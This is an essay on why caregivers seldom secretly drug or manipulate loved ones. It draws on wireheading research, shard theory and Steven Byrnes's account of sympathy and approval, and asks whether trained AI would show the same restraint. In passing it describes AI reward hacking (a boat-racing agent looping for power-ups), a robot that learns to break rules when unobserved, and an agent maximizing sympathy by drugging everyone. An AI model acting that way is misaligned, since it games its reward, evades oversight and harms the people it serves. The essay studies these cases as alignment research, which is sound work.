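# Why caregivers rarely drug or manipulate the people they love, and whether AI would show the same restraint

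## Why caring about someone's happiness could lead to drugging them

People generally want those they love to be happy, and they feel better themselves when their loved ones seem happy. A father relaxes when his sick child laughs. One simple account of this motive is that a caregiver's brain produces a reward when a loved one seems happier, and that caring consists of doing whatever makes the loved one seem happier.

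Conversation, patience and practical help lift a miserable person's mood slowly and only a little, while some drugs can lift it within an hour. If caregivers simply did whatever made their loved ones seem happiest, we would expect many of them to drug those people secretly, but judging from ordinary life, few do.

Caring about someone's happiness may tempt people to drug them. In *Social drives 1*, a theory of the brain's social instincts, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that sympathy gives people some motive to put antidepressants in an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes, or to force them into an "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions. He says this motive also pushed people towards the lobotomies of the past. On his view, most people feel some of this motive but something else outweighs it, which leaves the question of what that is.

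### Wireheading, and wireheading someone else

The most extreme known case of an animal pursuing the feeling of success without the success came from a laboratory accident. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds, then at McGill University, was implanting electrodes in rats' brains to study a region that controls sleep. Thompson's memoir of his colleague, *James Olds* (1999), reprints Olds's own account. One electrode missed its target. Olds gave the rat with that electrode a brief current whenever it entered one corner of a box, and it kept going back. He could lead it to a different corner within five minutes by giving it another pulse for each step in the right direction. He then kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. It ran to the spot halfway down one arm where the current came on, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

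Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Researchers then let the rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later article for general readers, Olds reported that rats pressed it more than twice a second when the current went to the brain sites where the effect was strongest. To reach the lever, rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated four times as much shock as a hungry rat will accept for food. Other rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day, just enough to stay healthy. When they were offered the lever during that time, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not stepped in.

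Food, warmth and sex normally set off activity in these parts of the brain, and the activity leads the animal to seek them again. The electrode produces the same activity without any of them. The science fiction writer Larry Niven named the practice "wireheading" in a 1969 novella about people addicted to electric current. The term now means producing a signal of success, for example by stimulating the brain's reward system, without the success it normally indicates.

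People can neglect the rest of their lives for artificially produced pleasure. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells a case report from 1986. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself with a dial. She found the stimulation erotic. Over the next two years she spent whole days using it, lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

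The rats may not have been enjoying themselves, despite the phrase "pleasure center." Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, points to work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge showing that "wanting" and "liking" depend on distinct systems in the brain. An animal's frantic lever pressing can show that it wants the current without showing how good the current feels. A caregiver could therefore be wrong to assume that something makes a person happy because they keep asking for it.

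Wireheading others means making another person feel good directly, by drugs, stimulation or illusion, instead of making their life go well. Olds came across the idea early, when a friend was writing a novel in which a boy and a girl both had wires in their brains and stimulators in their pockets. At the end, the boy shyly proposed, "Let's exchange pushbuttons." Olds thought this was funny and not a danger, because nobody would let a surgeon drill into their head except for urgent therapy. His reason for not worrying was only that the method was inconvenient, which leaves open what two people in love would do if they had the buttons.

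Doctors can change how happy some patients feel by adjusting the voltage of electrodes implanted in their brains. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, who had electrodes in a central part of the reward system. Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts, the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked to go home a "little happier", and Synofzik refused.

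So Synofzik could have made a willing patient happier, and he declined. This is only weak evidence about love, because he was a professional with professional rules to follow, and he and two colleagues later argued in print that nobody had good evidence the extra happiness would benefit the patient. His caution had some basis, because a patient's mood can improve without recovery. Schermer, in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt very happy with the same kind of treatment although it had not reduced her symptoms.

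### Reward, care and control in ordinary life

Reward here means a signal in a brain or a training process that strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward, as Byrnes puts it. Similarly, if a man tells a joke and his friend smiles, the man's brain produces reward, and he becomes a little more likely to tell jokes and to seek out this friend in future.

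After enough such evenings he may want the friend's company for its own sake, and cross town to get it without thinking about how he will feel. The friendship has become a learned value, something in the world that an agent wants for itself because pursuing it was rewarded in the past. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses almost the same case to introduce shard theory. Byrnes gives a similar account of how desires form, but adds that the brain keeps learning, so a desire that stops predicting reward will soon fade. It is therefore debatable how firmly a learned value holds once the reward is easier to get elsewhere.

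Empathic concern is feeling for another person in need, which is different from being upset by their distress. A hospital visitor who feels concern will stay with the patient, while one who is mainly upset may find a reason to leave and will feel better after leaving.

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for what you believe is their own good. Most parents do this daily, and few people object. Christian gives the examples of stopping a child from pushing a piece of metal into an electrical socket and limiting candy and screen time. He suggests that this might be justified because the child, once grown, would be grateful. That defense is harder to make when the person is a competent adult, who can simply be asked.

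Manipulation is changing what someone feels, believes or does by means that bypass or exploit their judgment. A woman who does not want her partner to go out for the evening might act more hurt than she is, knowing that he will then stay. Someone who cares about other people is easier to manipulate in this way, and Byrnes notes that this care also gives those people a reason to display, or even make themselves feel, the emotions that get results.

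Secretly drugging someone to cheer them up is both paternalistic and manipulative. It denies them a choice about what goes into their body, and it changes their feelings in a way they have no chance to evaluate.

### The grieving friend

Suppose a caregiver has a grieving friend. The caregiver's reward is how much the friend's mood seems to improve minus the effort the caregiver spends, with both measured in the same units.

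| What the caregiver does | Rise in the mood the caregiver perceives | Cost in effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the friend and helps | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Secretly drugs the friend | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Stays away and does not think about it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest total, drugs the friend. If the drug isn't available, it stays away, because staying away totals 0 and doing what most people would call being a friend totals −1.

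Caring more about the friend's perceived mood makes this caregiver favor drugging even more strongly. Let *w* be the weight the caregiver puts on that mood, so that the table shows the case *w* = 1. For any *w*, talking is worth *w* − 2 and drugging is worth 9*w* − 1, so drugging beats talking by 8*w* + 1, a margin that grows with *w*. A very devoted maximizer, with *w* above 2, would at least sit with the friend if it had no drug. If it had the drug, it would prefer drugging to talking by a wider margin than a less devoted maximizer would. The problem is that the caregiver is maximizing perceived mood, and giving that mood more weight doesn't fix this.

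Children sometimes behave like this maximizer when adults reward them carelessly. Christian retells a story from the economist Joshua Gans, who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. He soon found that she was force-feeding the boy water, which increased the number of trips she was paid for.

Staying away scores zero, even though the friend is still miserable, because the reward depends on the mood the caregiver perceives. A caregiver who looks elsewhere perceives no misery and so loses no reward. Byrnes thinks real sympathy has the same weakness, because seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant and looking away relieves that feeling about as well as helping does. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant, or to blame. He finds it hard to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend.

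Both of the maximizer's choices are failures of care, because drugging the friend intrudes on them, staying away abandons them, and neither improves the friend's life. A good explanation of restraint has to account for people who visit and stay for three hours, then go home tired with the friend only slightly less sad. Explaining why people don't use the drug is not enough, because someone who has stopped visiting doesn't use it either.

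### Four explanations, and a doubt about the question

Writers on the subject have offered, or could offer, four main answers:

- Caring is a learned value and not a quantity to maximize, as shard theory holds, so the caregiver wants the friend's life to go well and has no particular interest in the signal that first taught them to want it.
- People want the approval of others, including others they only imagine, and Byrnes argues that this wish opposes the temptation that sympathy creates.
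- People want more than pleasure for those they love, such as true beliefs, real achievements and choices of their own, and a drugged friend has less of these.
- The means are lacking or punished: few people own a drug that would work, and those who use one on someone else risk prison.

These explanations can all be true together, but they lead to different predictions. If the last were the only reason for caregivers' restraint, a safe, cheap and undetectable drug would soon end it. If the first or the third is right, most caregivers would not use such a drug.

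Engineers already train AI systems with reward, and Christian describes how these systems find loopholes. One program that was meant to win a boat race drove in circles collecting power-ups. Designers who want to reward an AI system for human well-being therefore need to know whether human restraint comes from something the system would also acquire in training, or from social wishes and legal penalties that it might lack.

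All four answers assume that caregivers rarely drug or deceive the people they love, which could be false. Everyday impressions are a poor guide because when secret drugging works, the person drugged doesn't find out and the person who did it has every reason to keep quiet. The count also depends on what is included. A daughter may crush a sedative into her confused mother's jam, a nurse may tell a dying man that his son is on the way when he isn't, and many people have poured a grieving friend a third whisky. The count ranges from small, if it includes only powerful drugs given in secret to healthy adults, to enormous, if it includes every comforting lie. Even a small count would be little evidence of restraint unless we knew how many caregivers ever had the drug, the opportunity and a reason to think they would get away with it.

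## The argument that caring is a learned value and not a quantity to maximize

If caregivers do hold back, even when they have the drug and would get away with using it, shard theory offers one explanation of why. The theory, which describes what human values are and how people come to have them, was set out by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum. If the theory is right, caregivers don't compare their options by the reward each would bring, so the large reward from drugging a friend doesn't draw them towards doing it.

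### How reward builds a value

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite produces reward, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a process researchers call credit assignment. The person had been thinking that seeing these friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was close, so those thoughts will come more easily on later evenings. Credit assignment doesn't make the person want reward, because they hadn't been thinking about reward.

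Turner allows for an exception when someone walks in thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, because that thought also comes before the reward and grows stronger. After enough such meals, the person could come to mainly want the feeling, which Turner describes as a path to wireheading. His argument therefore depends on what people usually think about just before something good happens to them.

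Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who enjoys juice. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review of the theory, recounts how the baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to picture where it might be. Pope and Turner call the result a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. In the smiling friend example that CHAI uses, the shard is about a friendship.

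A child forms many shards that concern other people. She comes to enjoy building forts with her brother, and she learns to bring her father a blanket when he is ill. Each shard is about a particular person and a way of being with them. Nothing in the process combines the shards into a wish to make other people as happy as possible.

When the child later has to choose, several shards may be active at once, and Pope and Turner picture them as bidding for and against plans. The juice shard favors plans that she expects to end with her drinking juice. She doesn't need to predict how much reward the juice will bring.

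### The grieving friend, scored by learned concerns

The maximizer scored secretly drugging a grieving friend at +8 and talking with the friend at −1. The next example instead gives the caregiver several learned concerns and no interest in reward as such. The numbers are again invented, and a positive number means the concern favors the option.

| Learned concern | Talks and helps | Secretly drugs | Stays away |
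|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the friend's conversation | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wants to help with the friend's loss | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Wants to be honest with the friend | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Wants to see the friend cheerful | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Dislikes effort | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | +3 | −3 | −2 |

This caregiver goes to see the friend. The table leaves out the +8, the reward the caregiver's brain would produce once the drug had worked, because none of the concerns listed is about the caregiver's own reward. The drug does nothing about the friend's loss, makes the friend worse company and requires a lie. Staying away also scores badly here, although the maximizer preferred it to talking. This account therefore explains both why people visit and why they don't use the drug.

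The wish to see the friend cheerful favors the drug, which makes the argument look weaker, but leaving it out is hard to justify. In CHAI's example, the friend's smile comes immediately before the reward, so credit assignment should produce a wish to see the friend smile along with a habit of telling jokes. The table gives the drug only +2 for this wish, on the assumption that it formed around smiles with ordinary causes and responds weakly to a drugged one. If the wish rose in full with the friend's mood, as the maximizer's reward did, it would contribute +9 for drugging and +1 for talking. The caregiver would then use the drug, because drugging would total +4 and talking +3.

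A caregiver talks to a friend rather than drugging them if the other concerns favor talking by a larger margin than the wish for a cheerful friend favors drugging. In the table these margins are 7 and 1, and in the altered version the second is 8. Shard theory gives no way to calculate either margin in advance, so it is easy to fit to whatever a caregiver does.

Byrnes would probably trace much of the largest objection to the drug, the −3 for dishonesty, to the wish for approval rather than to talking and helping. Without the −3, talking would still score higher than the drug, 3 to 0.

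### What rests on brain research and what rests on introspection

Olds's rats are good evidence that reward strengthens what came before it. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx sets out the standard model of this kind of learning in a talk, *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). An animal's brain holds an estimate *V* of how much reward each situation will lead to. When situation *s* is followed by reward *r* and a new situation *s′*, the error in the estimate is

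δ = *r* + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

and the brain adds this error, or a fraction of it, to *V*(*s*). If a mouse hears a sound it has no expectations about and then gets cheese worth 1, the error is 1, and the sound now predicts something good. De Font-Reaulx cites work from 1997 by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who found that the activity of dopamine in the brain follows this error.

*Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, since animals learn to respond differently in different settings. It adds that the theory neglects top-down influences on what people value, which may make values less tied to particular settings. In De Font-Reaulx's example of such an influence, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less without having taken a bite. If reasoning can change what people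 want so directly, it might also lead a caregiver to drug someone.

Twin studies show that some of the variation in people's attitudes is inherited, so experience isn't the only source of differences in values. Turner has replied that genes could have this effect by changing how a brain learns, without specifying any particular value. That may be right, but then two caregivers with similar childhoods could differ a good deal in their restraint.

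There is also some evidence for the bidding, from the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Separate regions of its brain each promote one behavior, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum holds back all but the behavior with the strongest signal. This doesn't show what makes a signal strong, however. In the standard model, *V* is an estimate of future reward, so a caregiver who acts on *V* is in one sense acting on expected reward. Shard theory depends on the caregiver's estimates coming mostly from past rewards rather than from a new calculation of the reward the drug would bring.

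That step matters more for caregivers than any other part of the argument, but it has the least evidence from brains. Turner supports it with thought experiments and his own sense of how people decide, and he presents it as his "current best model".

### People who decline to wirehead themselves

Turner developed his argument to explain why people don't usually wirehead themselves. He suggests that people come to care about things such as dogs, and that someone absorbed in stimulating their own brain would no longer look after a dog. People judge wireheading by what they care about now, so they turn it down.

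He also imagines an AI that a person trains by pressing a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. Suppose the AI comes to want trash put away, and later understands what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press the button and then put away less trash, so it leaves the button alone. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a human version, in which a man halfway through a long disarmament project refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed.

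The surgery alone could explain why hardly anyone asks for an electrode. People accept a lot of artificial reward when it is easy to get, and many spend hours a day on social media and video games. Turner himself thinks most people about to eat pizza would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He concludes that people usually care at least weakly about how they feel. They could care about how their friends feel in the same way, and a drug would satisfy that concern.

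Shard theory is also better at explaining why people don't wirehead themselves than why they don't wirehead others. The man in Byrnes's example refuses the drug because it would stop him from working for disarmament. A caregiver who drugs a friend keeps their own values and can still act on them, so the restraint has to come from concerns about the friend, such as wanting a real conversation and not wanting to lie.

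### Planners who aim at reward

The writer Gwern objects, in an exchange quoted in *Non myopia stories*, that Turner's conclusion covers only simple learners and that "model-based" learners do optimize reward. A model-free learner repeats actions that were rewarded, while a model-based learner predicts what each option would lead to and picks the best. If someone moves a mouse's cheese, the mouse may return to the old place several times before it learns, but a person who hears about the move can go straight to the new place. People plan this way for important decisions, and secretly drugging a friend takes planning.

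Training that only strengthens whatever has worked can also turn a simple learner into one that pursues reward. Suppose a program chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. Without memory, it learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. If it has a record of its past rewards and is trained in the same way through many such changes, it will try the right lever after a few failures on the left, without further training.

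Turner replies that his lesson still applies to model-based learners, but he concedes that a system optimizes reward if it mostly works by searching possible futures and ranking them on an explicit measure of reward. In 2023 he added a note to his essay limiting its analysis to model-free "policy gradient" methods, which adjust a program towards actions that have earned reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the plan that earns the most reward, and Turner examines what they require. In one method, the learner estimates the value of every possible situation and passes each value back to the situations that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, its value eventually reaches the learner's present location, and the learner sets off to get it. People never evaluate every possibility, and most never try cocaine. Most caregivers have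 never secretly drugged anyone either, so they have never felt the reward that might follow.

The ability to plan does not alone make reward a person's goal. Someone can plan a Saturday with a grieving friend and choose the plan that would help most. But a caregiver who can plan can know the drug would work without having tried it, and so loses some of the protection that inexperience gives simpler learners.

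Imagining the result may also bring some of the reward forward. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that people can get reward just by thinking. If you realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel good now, although nothing new has happened. Picturing the friend cheerful after the drug could also feel good and make the idea more attractive, so some of the +8 could affect the choice after all. Picturing the friend finding out, however, would feel bad.

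Some people who agree with Gwern think humans try to maximize reward but do it badly. On this view, a man refuses an experience machine because he vividly imagines his family's distress at losing him, and this outweighs years of pleasure that he imagines only vaguely. This explains the refusal as well as shard theory does. The two explanations make different predictions when there is no vivid bad outcome to imagine. If drugging a friend would make him happy and nobody would ever find out, a poor maximizer should be strongly tempted to do it, while a caregiver who wants real conversations with the friend should not.

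Turner has since become less confident that his original reasoning applies to AI, because a language model has read about reward before anyone trains it with reward. The reasoning still applies to children, who make friends long before they learn that brains have reward systems.

### Reward as evidence

In the standard models, reward both corrects the learner's estimates and is what the learner tries to get. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing plays both roles in people. Innate signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to drive learning. But if people also aimed at those signals, love and science would only be ways to get more of them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

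Some researchers instead identify reward with achieving goals people have acquired, such as their children's well-being. De Font-Reaulx objects that this makes it hard to explain how people acquired those goals, because learning already requires something to aim at.

He himself proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to obtain, which he calls basic value. Light on the retina similarly helps us judge how far away a tree is, but the distance is not a fact about the retina. In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines how much basic value each outcome has. The agent revises its beliefs about θ after each signal and aims for the greatest expected basic value. He doesn't assume that basic value exists outside the mind. For example, we could explain a man's behavior by his pursuit of holiness even if nothing in the world is holy.

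An agent like this would not wirehead itself, because doing so would give it misleading evidence. Once it knows that a signal is artificial, it can disregard the signal, as we can disregard an optical illusion.

Turner and de Font-Reaulx agree that the signal need not be the goal. But Pope and Turner describe many separate concerns, while de Font-Reaulx thinks every motive aims at the same quantity. If he is right, a caring person may also be maximizing something, and the earlier maximizer's mistake was maximizing the wrong thing, the friend's perceived mood.

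If a caregiver values a grieving friend's smile as a sign that the friend's life is improving, a smile caused by a secret drug is no evidence of that. But if the caregiver's basic values include the friend's pleasure, the drug produces real pleasure, which the caregiver values in itself. Evidentialism therefore gives people a stronger reason not to fake their own reward than not to drug someone else.

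De Font-Reaulx also notes that learning can fail when the signals are systematically misleading, as when healthy eating matters but sugar provides the signal. A caregiver who had learned about other people's well-being only from their smiles might have this problem. His argument is philosophical and appeals to familiar behavior. For example, we regard compulsive phone scrolling as unhealthy, and we can resist it when we think about it.

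### Values that stop paying

Byrnes thinks desires fade once they stop predicting reward, which counts against shard theory's account of restraint. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he separates learning what to want from learning about the world. Someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda still wants the same things as before, while a depressed person who stops enjoying an old hobby no longer wants to do it.

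Losing desires in this way is a serious problem for the caregiver who visits. Talking with the friend scored +3 on the caregiver's learned concerns but brought a reward of −1 in the maximizer's table. Suppose the caregiver's brain starts with an estimate of +3 and moves it a tenth of the way towards the actual reward at each visit. After *n* visits the estimate is −1 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below zero at the fourteenth visit. Someone who visited every week would be reluctant to go after about three months.

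Some caregivers wear out like this, but others keep going for years. They may get more reward from visits than the table includes, perhaps because the friend is grateful or they are proud of being loyal. If not, their values must be harder to unlearn than they are in this model.

Byrnes has a partial explanation for why compassion lasts. He thinks the brain first detects other people through innate responses to things like faces and voices, and learns from those encounters to recognize thoughts about people. When nobody is present, this learning pauses, but the brain still uses what it has learned. People can therefore feel bad about suffering they will never see. Byrnes says he would refuse to vaporize a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea, even if no one would ever know.

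His explanation helps with cases of secrecy and distance, but less with a friend in the same room. A drugged friend smiles and sounds relaxed, so the caregiver's brain would keep learning, and most of what it learned would favor the drug.

### After the first dose

People can protect their values by avoiding experiences that would change those values. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Turner similarly advises keeping cocaine out of the crib until children can understand the consequences of addiction. Both accept that this may not work once someone has tried the drug.

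Addiction is an awkward case for both shard theory and de Font-Reaulx. Holton and Berridge (2014) point out in *Addiction between compulsion and choice* that alcohol and heroin addicts often relapse long after withdrawal is over. Addicts may think the drug is nasty and worthless and still want it intensely, so someone can keep their other values, which shard theory relies on, and still fail to act on them. An addict may also know exactly where the pleasure comes from and be unable to disregard it, contrary to what de Font-Reaulx's account would suggest. However, addictive drugs act directly on the user's brain, unlike the sight of a calmer friend, so a caregiver would presumably feel a weaker pull.

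Shard theory still predicts that a caregiver who has sedated someone once and felt relief is more likely to do it again. Imagine a woman whose father has dementia and shouts through the night. One night she is exhausted and gives him one of her own sleeping pills. He falls asleep within an hour, and she is relieved. Her relief is a reward that strengthens the thoughts she had beforehand: that he would never settle, that the pills were in the bathroom cabinet, that one couldn't hurt. On the next bad night, these thoughts should come sooner and meet less resistance.

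The example of the grieving friend shows how quickly this could happen. The caregiver's estimate for secret drugging started at −3, but the drugging would bring a reward of 8, which would affect every decision after the first. If each dose moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward, the estimate after *n* doses is 8 − 11 × 0.9ⁿ. It is −1.9 after one dose, slightly better than staying away. It becomes positive at the fourth dose and passes the +3 for talking at the eighth.

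Because drugging starts at −3, something other than the caregiver's usual concerns, such as exhaustion or a doctor's suggestion, has to prompt the first dose. Restraint should therefore be weakest where a first dose is routine. A maximizer who understood sedatives would start on the first bad night without any such prompting.

Repeated sedation alone would not confirm the prediction. People who sedate someone once may do it again because they have more difficult patients or fewer scruples than people who never do. A better test would take caregivers who gave one dose for the same reason and compare those whose patients settled with those whose patients did not. Even then, a sensible caregiver will repeat what worked, so the clearest evidence would be caregivers who keep giving the drug after the nights have become quiet, or after a doctor has told them it is doing harm.

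## The argument that the wish for approval holds sympathy in check

Byrnes thinks people refrain from drugging those they love mainly because they care what others think of them. A woman who gives her father a sleeping pill may feel relieved when he falls asleep and still not want her brother to know how she did it. Shard theory instead attributes the restraint to what caregivers want for the other person. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes calls shard theory and other existing explanations of why people aren't ruthless "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying".

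### What sympathy does on its own

Byrnes uses "sympathy reward" to mean the reward a person gets when someone they care about seems happy, and the penalty when that person seems to suffer. "Approval reward" is the reward from other people's approval, real or imagined. When a mother gives her daughter a bicycle, the daughter's delight brings the mother sympathy reward, and the daughter's thanks bring her approval reward.

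*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers what AI designers could borrow from human motivation. Byrnes writes that a powerful agent with only sympathy reward might end up "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips". In people, sympathy is a motive for secretly giving others antidepressants, putting them in experience machines or lobotomizing them, and, according to *Social drives 1*, for rescuing them from struggles they find meaningful. Approval reward counteracts this motive, and Byrnes thinks it is usually stronger, so most people don't want to do these things.

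In Byrnes's account, sympathy has other bad effects. It tempts people to look away from suffering. People can also keep looking but stop seeing a person, for example by focusing on someone's deformities instead of their face. Byrnes thinks people keep paying attention partly because they want approval, and it is pleasant to imagine how compassionate they would look to others. He also credits love, a general drive to think about other people, and anxiety, which draws attention back to a problem they would rather forget.

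Sympathy can also lead people to give others what they would like themselves. A man who gets over his sorrows at parties may drag a grieving friend to one. Byrnes thinks inattentive people are especially prone to this, because we assume by default that others feel as we would and correct the assumption only when we notice it is wrong.

Finally, someone who badly wants a person to feel better now may leave that person worse off later or harm somebody else. Byrnes considers this the main truth in the psychologist Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy*. A father who keeps his anxious daughter home from every exam gives her calm mornings, but she becomes less and less able to sit one. Secretly drugging a friend could involve all of these mistakes. The caregiver no longer has to see the grief, assumes that the friend would want the drug, and makes the evening cheerful but risks leaving the friend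 dependent next year.

### One circuit for both rewards

Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that a single circuit deep in the brain produces both rewards.

1. Innate detectors for things like faces and voices signal that a person is there.
2. For a fraction of a second, your brain ignores the state of your own body. If a feeling such as stress comes to mind in that moment, the circuit treats it as Zoe's.
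3. If you regard Zoe as a friend, her apparent pleasure gives you reward and her apparent displeasure gives you a penalty. If you regard her as an enemy, the signs are reversed.
4. The more important Zoe seems to you, the larger the reward or penalty. A boss's bad mood therefore affects people more than a neighbor's.

The circuit that produces sympathy can also produce the wish for approval, without a separate mechanism. Eye contact with Zoe triggers the circuit strongly, and it happens when Zoe is thinking about you. Your brain is therefore most sensitive to Zoe's feelings when many of them are about you. After enough of these moments, you want Zoe not only to feel good but to feel good about you.

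This also lets Byrnes explain why some people are kind but don't much mind what others think of them, while some are the reverse. A woman who barely reacts to people until they look at her or speak to her will mostly learn to want approval. Someone who reacts as strongly to a voice across the room as to being spoken to will learn more compassion.

### Disapproval from someone who isn't there

A friend who doesn't know they were drugged can't disapprove of it, so Byrnes's argument requires approval reward to work without an observer. He begins explaining how it could with the example of a spider.

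Seeing a large spider is unpleasant, and so is knowing that it is there. If the brain penalized only the sight, you would soon learn to solve the problem by closing your eyes. Byrnes concludes that the reward system responds to thoughts that resemble the things that originally set it off, and that these thoughts bring real rewards or penalties. A learner therefore can't discover that the thoughts are harmless.

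On his account, thoughts about other people work the same way. A caregiver who considers putting a drug in a grieving friend's tea pictures the friend's face on learning about it, and this hurts while the caregiver is still planning. The plan therefore seems bad whether or not the friend would ever find out.

Byrnes illustrates the point in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) with Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex could win the real Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest too. But the Hugh in Alex's imagination knows everything Alex knows, including the trick, and is appalled. Byrnes adds that Alex might go ahead anyway if he had strong enough reasons, since imagined disapproval is only one of several considerations.

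An ordinary reward for good behavior would not have this effect. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following them, and to break them when nobody is looking. A person's brain, by contrast, has access to the person's plans and can penalize one that no one else knows about.

*Social drives 2*, the 2025 sequel to Byrnes's post on sympathy, says that knowing an act will stay secret doesn't stop the reaction, because the act still resembles earlier ones that other people discovered. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which would make most people nervous even if they were sure it couldn't get out. But he says the resulting reluctance might be very small, and he is confident of it only in the short term.

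People do seem to restrain themselves in private. The Ethics Centre reports on experiments in which people roll a die where nobody can see them and gain by reporting a high number. They cheat, but only a little. Effron, who studies organizational behavior at London Business School, says people ask themselves whether they can cheat without feeling like a bad person, rather than whether they can get away with it. Byrnes would expect this, but people who had learned to value honesty would behave the same way. The stakes are small and cheating at dice relieves nobody's suffering, so we can't tell from these experiments how private restraint holds up against strong sympathy.

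### The grieving friend, with approval added

The maximizer in the original example scored each option by the rise in the friend's perceived mood, minus the effort. The table below adds the approval the caregiver imagines, again using invented numbers.

| What the caregiver does | Mood minus effort | Imagined approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the friend and helps | −1 | +4 | 3 |
| Secretly drugs the friend | +8 | −12 | −4 |
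| Stays away | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Helping now has the highest total. If *w* is the weight the caregiver puts on approval, helping totals 4*w* − 1, drugging 8 − 12*w*, and staying away −3*w*. Helping beats staying away once *w* is above 1/7, and beats drugging once *w* is above 9/16. A caregiver who has no drug will therefore visit even if the wish for approval is fairly weak, but one who has a drug will refrain from using it only if the wish is about four times as strong.

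Stronger sympathy still makes drugging more attractive. Let *s* be the weight on the friend's mood, which is 1 in the table. Helping beats drugging only if 16*w* is more than 8*s* + 1. With *w* at 1, the caregiver would use the drug if *s* were above 15/8, a little less than twice its value in the table. Byrnes makes a similar point in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He argues that extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing. He infers that some range in between must work, but he doesn't know where it lies.

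Suppose that only real disapproval counts. The friend will notice a visit or an absence, so those scores stay the same. But the friend will disapprove of the drug only after finding out about it. If the probability of that is *p*, and *w* is 1, drugging totals 8 − 12*p*, which is more than the 3 for helping whenever *p* is below 5/12, or about 42%. Someone slipping a tasteless drug to a friend who trusts them would probably expect a much lower risk. Fear of real observers would therefore not protect the friend, so if caregivers hold back even in secret, it must be because of imagined observers.

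How much imagined disapproval can explain depends on how painful it is. If it has a fraction *k* of the force of real disapproval, and the friend will certainly never find out, drugging totals 8 − 12*k*, and the caregiver refrains only if *k* is above 5/12. A one-in-ten chance of discovery lowers that threshold only to about 0.35. Nobody has measured *k*. If people's reluctance about secret acts is as small as Byrnes says it might be, his account explains why they don't drug their friends openly but not why they don't do it secretly.

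In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating this. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. If discovery were inconceivable, he would never picture it, and he might lie freely. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet he will happily disagree in public with people who will think less of him for it. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is protecting his pride in being honest.

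The pessimist also says that people tend to start behaving irrationally or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee always had colleagues and a public to answer to, unlike someone who looks after a confused parent alone. Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only under the right conditions.

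### Where approval gives little protection

The wish for approval restrains people only from doing what they think others would condemn. In the example, drugging scores 8 before approval is counted and helping scores 3 in total, so the caregiver uses the drug if the imagined disapproval is milder than −5. That can happen even if friends and neighbors still disapprove of secret drugging, as long as they mind it less than half as much as they did in the table.

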